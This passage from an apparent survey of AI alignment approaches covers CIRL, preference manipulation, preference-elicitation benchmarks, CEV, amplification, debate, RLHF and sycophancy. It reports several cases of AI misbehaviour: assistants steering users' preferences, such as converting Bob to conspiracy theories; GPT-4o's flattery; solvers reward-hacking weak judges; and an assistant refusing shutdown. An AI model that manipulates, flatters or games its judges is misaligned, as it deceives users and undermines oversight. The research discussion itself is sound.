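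The test doesn't prove that no preference exists, because the person may have one and not know it yet, like the newcomer who has tried neither tea nor coffee. To rule this out, one would have to give them all the relevant experience and information and see whether they still hesitated. Infante and colleagues have unexpected support from Hausman, who also denies that sound reasoning must always produce a complete ranking.

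A single reward function cannot represent incomplete preferences, because it gives each option one number, and for any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. A set of reward functions can represent them, if a person counts as preferring one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher. For example, if Joe gives pleasure a weight of w and health a weight of 1 − w, and nothing about him determines w more exactly than between 0.4 and 0.6, the set contains a reward function for each value of w in that range.

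| Option | Pleasure | Health | Value if w = 0.4 | Value if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| Better cake | 11 | 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Fruit | 2 | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The better cake beats the ordinary cake for every w in the range, but neither cake beats the fruit for every w. The cake's pleasure would have to rise above 14 to settle the choice.

A CIRL assistant would treat the range as its own ignorance about a single true w. If it averaged over the range, it would use w = 0.5, score cake and fruit at 6 each, and conclude that Joe was indifferent. The better cake would score 6.5, so the assistant would confidently bring it. Joe's values leave the choice between that cake and the fruit open, but the assistant would settle it on the basis of slightly better icing. More data wouldn't correct this, because any single w must either rank one option above the other or make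 them equal.

An assistant can still be useful to someone with incomplete preferences. Joe might swap the better cake for fruit, which he is free to do, and later swap the fruit for ordinary cake, which he is also free to do. He would end up with something worse than what he started with by every one of his standards. An assistant that remembered the first cake could point this out without having any view on pleasure against health. (Incompleteness is one reason that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, covered with the alternatives to CIRL, gives for not modelling a person with one reward function. It also affects whether an assistant will let a person switch it off, as the section on deference explains.)

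### Preferences that the assistant can change

Joe chooses whatever is at the front of the counter, so whoever arranges the counter decides his lunch. AI assistants often have a similar influence because they decide what to mention first and what to leave out. Over months of use, they may change what a person cares about.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what this means for serving someone's preferences. Russell and Anca Dragan, who both worked on CIRL, are co-authors. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. For an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health might be easier than continuing to encourage her to eat well. Alice would end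 up truly satisfied, but her earlier self, who gave the first instruction, might be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues drop CIRL's assumption that θ stays fixed, which its defenders used to answer the charge of manipulation. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the assistant's action a affects both the next situation and the next reward function:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to every θ, the assistant can follow it, but otherwise somebody has to decide which version of the person to serve.

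Carroll and colleagues' simplest example is Bob, whom the assistant can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now rates each such recommendation −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it +100. If the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them, converting him scores −100 in the first round and +100 in each later one, for a total of 800 over ten rounds. Doing nothing scores 0, so converting him is the best plan by this measure. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over the long run have roughly this objective.

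An assistant that always used Bob's initial reward function would not try to change his preferences. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep feeding him conspiracy theories and never help him out of them. The same rule would make a therapy chatbot encourage whatever unhealthy thinking a client began with. Using the final reward function has the opposite problem, because the assistant helps to determine what that function is.

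Most readers will feel that the Bob who hasn't seen the conspiracy theories should decide, but that judgement comes from the story rather than the model. If the recommendations were piano lessons, which a child hates but is grateful for as an adult, the same numbers would describe a good influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of the problem sometimes isn't enough to identify the right objective. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about goals and mistakes, but here the assistant could know every θ exactly and still not know what to do.

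We could reasonably discount Bob's later ratings because he has acquired false beliefs, especially as θ in this model covers beliefs and emotions as well as values. But that doesn't help with Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. He might foresee this and still want to become a poet, in which case neither his earlier nor his later self is wrong about the facts.

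Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either leads to influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the assistant often does nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people find acceptable ways to help their friends as those friends change, without having solved the problem.

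### Tests of assistants that help people form preferences

If people form some of their preferences during a conversation, an assistant that only asks what they want will often get a poor answer. Several recent benchmarks test whether language models can do better.

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) studies the easier case, in which the preferences already exist. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues gave a simulated user up to three hidden preferences and let an assistant ask one question per turn, for at most ten turns, before answering a request or summarising a text. A simpler test used the game of 20 Questions. The assistants were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small open models, all much weaker than current systems. GPT-4o played both the user and the judge. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of hidden preferences.

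One of the published conversations shows how hard it is to keep preferences fixed, even in a simulation. The simulated user wants a restaurant in Mumbai and has one assigned preference, to avoid spicy food. A model asks which regions of India the user is curious about, and the user says it would like to explore the food of Maharashtra, which isn't in its instructions. The model spends two more turns on regional dishes and festivals before learning about the spice on its fifth question. Tsaknakis and colleagues rightly present this as a case of narrow questioning. But the user also seems to have produced a new preference because the model asked for one, and the scoring doesn't account for that.

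Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, built a benchmark called CoShop that simulates shoppers who don't know enough to say what they want. Someone buying their first hiking boots can give a price, may need to see some boots before they can say what style they like, and can't have an opinion on the depth of the grooves in the sole until somebody explains why it matters. CoShop's shoppers likewise can state some preferences when asked, but others only after they get an example or a technical explanation.

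Each simulated shopper has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. The assistant talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper then picks one, using only the preferences they have become aware of, and the team succeeds if that item is the target. Saracay and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b with 100 shoppers in each of three domains.

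| Domain | Best model | Target among its five recommendations | Shopper picked the target | Share of preferences the shopper became aware of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion | GPT-5.2 | 65% | 56% | 46% |
| Films | GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 46% | 40% |
| Books | GPT-4.1 mini | 21% | 20% | 38% |

The models had enough search skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received the complete list of preferences at the start, but when it had to work with these shoppers, the team's accuracy fell to 27.6%. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when they couldn't. GPT-5.2 also ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. No model volunteered technical explanations.

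Saracay and colleagues tried a crude fix, replacing GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete lists of their features, and its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. This suggests that these models failed largely because they gave shoppers too little information, though newer models may do better without such help.

The study also included 25 real people, who answered questions about ten features of a sweater. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. This supports the idea that questions alone aren't enough. It is weaker evidence that the explanations revealed something about the person, because any written preference counted as a success, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's students also gave an answer every time.

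*DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains models to help users discover what they want. Kim, Lee and colleagues give each simulated user a tree of wishes that runs from vague to specific. A user who asks for a poem about an animal may want one about a pet, and more specifically a tabby cat, but cannot say so until the model mentions or writes about one. A near miss, such as a poem about a dog, can also bring the user closer to discovering that. The model earns one point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

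The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen scored 45.2 for wishes discovered, compared with 39.0 for the same model when it was only prompted to help users explore. Llama's score in technical writing didn't improve. The successful models alternated between offering several options and developing one of them.

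Kim and colleagues then recruited 75 real people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the prompted model. If the groups were equal in size, those percentages represent 21, 20 and 18 people, so the ratings alone are weak evidence of a difference. Participants also tended to finish sooner with the trained model. Some said it "anticipated what I was thinking", while others found its options overwhelming or standardised.

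People also need to be able to judge what an assistant offers. A programmer may reject an excellent rewrite of their code because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this by letting a proposal's distance d from the current version count against it:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[gain − ρ × g(d)] / β))

Here "gain" is how much better the proposal is by the user's own standard, g(d) is how hard the proposal is to evaluate, and ρ is how much that difficulty deters this user. The assistant has to learn both the user's standard and ρ from what the user accepts and rejects.

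The assistant learns most about ρ from proposals the user will probably turn down. In the paper's illustration, the gain equals d, g(d) is d², ρ is 0.5 and β is 1. The user is most likely to accept a proposal at distance 1, with a 62% chance. The most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3, where the chance of acceptance is 17%. An assistant that always sought approval would keep making tiny suggestions and never find out whether the user could handle a larger one. In simulations on abstract graphs, an assistant that planned for what it would learn from each response did better than simpler ones when difficulty of evaluation was the main obstacle. Zhu and colleagues did not test the assistant with real users.

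### Forming a preference and steering it

In all four studies, the simulated user's preference exists before the conversation begins. CoShop assigns a target item, DiscoverLLM a tree of wishes, and the evaluability model a fixed standard of value. An assistant that steered a CoShop shopper towards the wrong boots would lose points only because the designers had already decided which boots were right. The studies test whether an assistant can help people become aware of a preference they already have. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an assistant would have more influence over people who begin with no direction.

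That influence would matter if developers trained such a model on real people. The simulator awards a point only when a suggestion matches a branch of the tree. Real people have no visible tree, so the obvious substitute is to award a point whenever the person adopts a suggestion. The model would then get the same point for persuading a writer that they wanted a tabby cat as for helping them realise that they already did. In both cases, the writer might say that the model had anticipated their thoughts.

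Satisfaction afterwards can't be used to tell the two apart, because the satisfied Alice and the converted Bob would both approve of what their assistants did. Stability can't be used either, because a successfully steered preference would also be stable, even though only four of the 75 conversations in Kim and colleagues' study contained a real change of mind.

A better test would give everyone the same facts and randomly vary something that shouldn't matter, such as which option the assistant describes first. Comparing people with and without an assistant isn't enough, because an assistant that explains what the grooves on a boot are for may help people by changing which boots they want. Suppose 70% of customers choose the chicken when the assistant describes it first, and 40% when it describes the salad first. Then the order decided the meal for at least 30% of customers. None of the four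 studies made this comparison.

Such a result would show that the assistant had shaped the preference, but not that it had done anything wrong. Whoever describes the dishes has to start with one, and a customer like Joe will choose it. To detect steering, researchers would also need to train or pay two assistants to favour different dishes, let both describe the dishes truthfully, and see whether each assistant's customers shifted toward the dish that assistant gained from. They could then tell customers about the arrangement and ask them to choose again. Customers who were only following the assistant's emphasis might change their minds, but those who had learned something useful about the salad would have no reason to.

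## Alternatives that ask what the person would want on reflection

If customers are told that an assistant gains from selling them salad, and can then choose again, their better-informed choice takes priority over their first one. Several proposals make this a general rule, under which the assistant works out what the person would choose or approve after learning more, thinking for longer or hearing both sides, and acts on that. The takeaway customer then doesn't have to know what they want at nine o'clock, as long as they would know after this kind of reflection.

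### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

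Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this reasoning to the whole of humanity. An AI would start with detailed knowledge of people's minds, perhaps complete readouts of their brains. It would then predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", allowing for how they would change if they lived and argued with each other for longer. The AI would act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree.

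A personal version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would do the same for one person. The AI would predict what the takeaway customer would want if they knew how badly they sleep after fried food, had a week to think about dinner, and had as much self-control as they wish they had. This requires only that the AI can read and predict the customer's mind. It also works for the newcomer who has tried neither tea nor coffee, because the AI would predict what they would want after tasting both.

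Yudkowsky describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be unreliable.

- Spread is unpredictability. For example, the best possible prediction might be that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred might reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the present person. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

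Where extrapolations diverge, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. This doesn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies protecting the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down. (Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demotes the rules about agreement to provisional suggestions, because they might make a poor first version too hard to replace.)

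This caution seems sensible, but it raises the original objection again. If the customer would prefer chicken in half of their possible futures and salad in the other half, the assistant has to wait for the actual customer to decide, and they will decide at nine o'clock, when they are tired and have the app open.

Somebody also has to choose what knowledge and experience to give the imagined version of the person. One programmer might have the imagined customer spend a year reading nutrition research, and another might have them spend it cooking and eating with friends. Both versions would know more than the real customer, but they might disagree about whether to choose chicken.

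Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers write the first version of the procedure, but argues that it only has to be good enough to work out which procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one. He admits that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He also considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But someone from 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages, so he isn't sure that people in the present should have a veto over the future.

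*Learning meta preferences* suggests that the person should also set the standard for what counts as an improvement. An influence on their choices is a bias only if they regard it as one, at some level of reflection. For example, a diner orders apple pie over blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Most people would disown this switch, saying that options they don't take shouldn't affect their choice. Yet most people approve of a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, which breaks the same principle because the guest would have taken a different slice if the largest had not been there. The assistant would therefore need to know the person's principles and when they think each one applies. The post lets higher-level views override lower ones, but it acknowledges that an assistant could influence which principles people endorse through its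 choice of questions.

### Whether an improved self has authority over the actual one

Philosophers were discussing improved selves long before CEV. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and reasoned without error. He treats the informed self as an adviser, who considers what the actual person should want in their own situation. What the informed self wants for itself may be irrelevant. A person who knew everything might lose interest in food and want only to work on a difficult mathematical problem, but that has little to do with what is good for the actual person.

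Ideal adviser theories define a person's good, while CEV is only meant to find it, as the LessWrong post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* discusses. CEV could therefore be useful even if the ideal adviser definition were wrong. But a personal version of CEV still needs the improved self to give an answer, and some of the philosophical objections suggest that the improved self might not have one.

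David Sobel objected that the adviser would have to know what it is like to live each possible life. If the adviser lived these lives one after another, each would affect their reaction to the next, so a different order could produce different advice. If they forgot each life before starting the next, they would have to recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives, and it is hard to say what a person in that state would feel about anything.

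Sobel also worried that an adviser used to a near-perfect life might see the customer's ordinary one as a healthy person sees severe brain damage, and conclude that the customer would be better off dead. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests that this results from loss aversion, since people typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. If the adviser's life is worth 100 and the customer's 60, the drop of 40 would feel like a drop of 80 to 100, even though the customer's life is good. The commenter proposes removing this distortion before consulting the adviser, but somebody must first decide that it is a distortion.

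Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people can't appreciate every kind of life from one point of view. For example, understanding what a devout life offers may take habits of attention that would prevent someone from understanding a gambler's life. A version of the person who had changed enough to appreciate both might no longer be recognisably the same person, and the actual person could reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should determine their choices.

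One response is to replace the single adviser with several. The post proposes simulating versions of the person that start from different times in their life and develop differently, then letting some of them vote and trade with one another in a parliament. No version then has to understand every life the person might lead. But whoever allocates the seats may determine the outcome. For example, giving five seats to versions who have studied nutrition and four to versions who have learned to cook could decide a vote on what the person should eat.

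These objections hardly affect Fred and the diamond. He wants the diamond now, so he can check the correction against a goal he already has. An improved self seems to have authority to the extent that the actual person would accept its reasons on hearing them. Sobel's and Rosati's advisers are too remote for that. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. He believes a very powerful AI needs different rules, because it might otherwise destroy someone by granting their wish. The rule for friends seems about right for an assistant that orders dinner.

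### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agent estimates how highly the person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. This avoids having to predict everything the person would want on reflection.

The person doesn't need to state a goal or foresee every situation, but they need to recognise a good action. In chess, the agent would make the moves the person considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects the agent's failures to be milder. If the person rates actions carelessly, the agent does a mediocre job that somebody will probably notice, whereas an agent that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

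Ratings also have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that the person knows whether it will. If the person always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for taking a detour, so the agent crosses. If the person rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, the agent takes the detour. Christiano also recommends that people give low ratings to risky actions that happen to turn out well.

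An assistant has never observed the takeaway customer after they have deliberated at length, so it needs a model of how they would do so. It has to make assumptions about whether the customer is hungry while deliberating and whether they hear from a nutritionist or a chef. In an online discussion of the two approaches, a commenter who leaned towards Christiano's similarly argued that an approval-directed agent also has to learn or specify what long consideration means. The commenter therefore didn't find it obvious that such an agent would be much more robust.

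An agent that searches long sequences of actions for high ratings might also find one whose description would mislead the person into approving it. Christiano replies that the agent should submit one action at a time, and that the person judging should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. An ordinary person would need help to stay smarter than an improving AI.

### Iterated amplification

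Christiano's method of providing that help is iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions by combining the answers to easier ones.

1. A developer trains an assistant to answer simple questions as the person would.
2. The person splits a harder question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the assistant, and combines the answers.
3. The developer trains a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly.
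4. The person uses copies of the new assistant to answer still harder questions, and the process repeats.

If the person splits every question into three, two levels of splitting produce 9 simple questions and ten levels produce 59,049. So the final assistant would approximate what somebody with thousands of helpers would conclude, even though the person only ever splits one question and combines a few answers at a time.

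Suppose the takeaway customer asks, "What should my assistant do about dinner on weeknights?" The table splits this question twice and gives invented answers.

| First-level question | Second-level question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does a heavy dinner cost me? | How long do I sleep after one? | 6.5 hours |
| | How long do I sleep after a light one? | 7.25 hours |
| | How much does the difference affect my work? | I make more mistakes before lunch |
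| What do I get out of it? | How long does the pleasure last? | About half an hour |
| | How often do I leave some of it? | Rarely |
| | How often would I enjoy a light dish as much? | On half of the evenings |
| Which matters more when they conflict? | What do I say at breakfast? | Sleep |
| | What do I say at nine o'clock? | Chicken |
| | Which of these answers should count? | No agreed answer |

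The first two groups of answers are useful. After a heavy dinner, the customer sleeps 45 minutes less and has a worse morning. The customer may not have realised that on half of the evenings they would enjoy a light dish just as much, so the assistant should bring one on those evenings. On the other evenings, the decision depends on the last row. The customer could split that question again by asking whether they regret the chicken and whether they would regret giving it up, but they would still have to decide when to ask about regret.

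Splitting a question into simpler ones can correct some systematic errors. A hungry person is less likely to misreport how long they slept than to misjudge whether they should have chicken. But if the same bias affects the answers to the simpler questions, every copy of the assistant learns it, and combining 59,049 biased answers helps no more than counting more of the customer's orders did.

### Debate

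Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires even less of the person. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and the person decides which made the better case. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If one debater told the takeaway customer that fried chicken doesn't affect their sleep, the other could point to the sleep records.

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy has the same structure as the common situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

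Two recent studies measured how people's answers changed after they had read or taken part in a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic.

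| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, all | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in every group, but among sceptics its final advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Consultancy was most harmful when the adviser argued for a false answer against judges who had started with the true one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept their answer.

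The 16-point gain in the second study is probably smaller than it looks. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. When Carro and colleagues asked other judges about a related claim after the debate, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than chance. Pooling judges' votes after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's confidence, helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges added nothing.

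Results for AI judges are mixed. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy on the specific claims dropped from 13.1% to 8.1%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the weaker model in each pair judging the stronger one's answer. Adding a critic raised a balanced measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked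 its claims instead of just summarising them. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues rightly treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since they tested only five pairs.

The weakest judges may do better when advisers collaborate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the two advisers worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

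Training is a harder test of debate, because the debaters can learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic that won when the solver lost, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a solver rewarded for correct answers. But in preliminary trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think such training probably leads to manipulation of the judge by default.

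All of these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell whether a judge had improved. None of the questions was about what the judge wanted. A debate could help the takeaway customer find out whether heavy dinners shorten their sleep. But if the debaters then argued about whether sleep matters more than chicken, there would be no known answer to check the customer's choice against. And if the customer formed a preference while reading the arguments, the more persuasive debater would have helped create the goal that the assistant then served.

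### How these schemes compare with CIRL

A CIRL assistant needs the person to know θ from the start and to act on it well enough to reveal it. The reflective schemes require less foresight, because someone who can't say what they want for dinner may still be able to rate a suggestion, answer a question about last night's sleep or choose between two arguments.

Each scheme that asks what a person would want on reflection must assume which changes to the person count as improvements. This assumption is normative, like those that separate goals from mistakes. A CIRL designer puts it into the model of error, for example by treating orders placed when tired as mistakes. A designer who prefers reflection might ask what the customer would order when rested. The two assistants bring the same dinner, and if tiredness is a good reason for wanting chicken, both are wrong when the customer is tired and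 orders it.

Reflection has a practical advantage because the person can do some of it themselves. The customer can sleep on a decision, read both arguments and see whether they still agree with the assistant's prediction. Debate keeps this advantage because the actual person decides, but CEV loses it as it extrapolates further.

Shah, who also worked on the debate-training study, has described CEV as English poetry about what we want, and assistance games as "math poetry" about the same thing. Neither, he argues, explains how to build an AI that does it. He thinks the mathematical version would behave well if its designers got the range of possible goals and the model of human behaviour exactly right. Such an AI would have good reason to keep learning. If it had a billion years ahead of it, spending a thousand of them to learn one more bit about people's goals would be worthwhile, provided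 that the information had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. (He also defends such an assistant when it refuses to be switched off, an issue for the section on deference.)

Shah doesn't work on assistance games, partly because they require explicit probabilities over an enormous range of reward functions, and nobody has good techniques for that. He also expects advanced AI to come from deep learning, which searches for a program that scores well on training examples. A program that keeps asking what the person wants, as a CIRL assistant does, could get the same score as one that doesn't, and a developer who saw only their answers on those examples couldn't tell them apart.

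## Alternatives in use or under test: feedback training, written principles and empowerment

Developers mostly train today's assistants on people's judgements of individual answers and on written principles about how an assistant should behave. Researchers are also testing assistants that learn inside an assistance game, and assistants that widen a person's options without inferring a goal. The takeaway customer's weakness for fried chicken causes a different problem for each of these methods.

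### Feedback training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has four steps.

1. Developers take a language model that predicts text and train it to imitate good answers.
2. People compare pairs of new answers and pick the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
4. Further training adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly.

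On TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Rohin Shah described the appeal of such methods. Raters only have to judge particular cases, so nobody needs to write out a reward function or even put the goal into words.

The reward model's scores normally come from the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(rater picks A) = exp(r(A)/β) / [exp(r(A)/β) + exp(r(B)/β)]

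This is noisy rationality with two options, and most developers set β to 1. With enough comparisons, the difference between the scores approaches β × ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who pick A. The formula accounts for raters' random errors but not for systematic bias.

Suppose the customer asks at nine o'clock whether another fried chicken would do any harm. Answer A reminds them how badly they slept after the last three, while answer B tells them they have earned it. A is better for them by 1 point, but B's pleasant tone adds 1.4 points to its appeal when they rate the answers. At β = 1, the customer picks A about 40% of the time. The reward model is trained only on these choices, so it scores B higher by 0.4. Adding a thousand raters with the same weakness would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

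Training then magnifies the error. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting too far from the model they started with. With a penalty of strength λ, the best assistant gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ). Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often and λ is 0.1. The odds of B become exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55 to 1, so B now appears 98% of the time, though it won 60% of the comparisons.

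Developers can choose different raters, ask them at a different time or, as in debate, give them a critic to point out flattery. Any of these changes might help the customer, but each depends on the developer's view of whose judgement to trust and when. That view is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions can't be derived from behaviour.

### Sycophancy

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new signal and other changes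 had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, started to withdraw the update three days after it had reached everyone, and later called the launch "the wrong call".

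The trial with users could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on the same kind of approval as the new training signal. If people like flattery when they rate an answer, they will also like it when they try out a model.

The episode is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it says only that each change may have played a part. The primary signal had limited the flattery until then, so a developer can use one kind of feedback to correct a bias in another, but only if it knows about the bias.

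A controlled study gives better evidence that people prefer answers that serve them worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict in their own lives with a model. Sycophantic answers made participants less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. Yet participants rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

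Whether the answers served participants worse depends partly on whether people should be readier to make peace, as the researchers believe. Someone whose flatmate really did steal from them may be better off not apologising. But it seems unlikely that most participants were in that position, and the ratings would push a reward model towards flattery either way.

Asking users to rate answers later might help. The developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A customer who rates a nine o'clock answer at breakfast has had a night to reconsider it. The delay is less reliable for advice about a quarrel, because after a week of feeling vindicated the person may have formed the preference that the flattery encouraged.

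### Learning the goal while helping

In the simplest form of feedback training, the learning ends before the assistant starts work. Shah and colleagues argued against separating learning from acting in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). On TalkRL, Shah contrasted reward learning with assistance. In reward learning, one module works out what the person wants, perhaps as a set of probabilities over reward functions, and passes the result to another module to act on. In assistance, a single system does both, and treats learning what the person wants as one way to help.

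In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. A robot that must finish learning before it acts can either guess, with perhaps one chance in three of being right, or wait for her. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, which is the same for all three pies, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish. If the crust takes an hour, she gets the right pie an hour sooner than if the robot had waited.

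Reward learning is a special case of assistance in which the person and the robot communicate in a first phase, and the robot acts without asking further questions in a second. A robot that may ask questions at any time can still follow any plan available to the two-phase robot, so at its best it does at least as well on average, provided its model of the person is right.

Shah distinguishes how a developer trains a system from what the trained system does. Developers could use human feedback to train an assistant that makes a pie crust and asks which filling the person wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that current RLHF discourages this because it rewards single replies that people rate highly, and people seldom rate a question as highly as an answer.

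None of this makes the assistant better at recognising a mistake. In the same interview, Shah considered a robot that infers people's values from the state of the world and assumes that people are noisily rational. From the trucks and cargo ships that carry food, it would infer that Western countries care a great deal about feeding their own citizens and only a little about hunger elsewhere. Shah thought this was maybe not what we wanted the robot to learn, but was in some sense accurate, judging by what those countries do rather than what they say. A robot that combined learning with acting would reach the same conclusion and then plan very efficiently on that basis.

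### AssistanceZero

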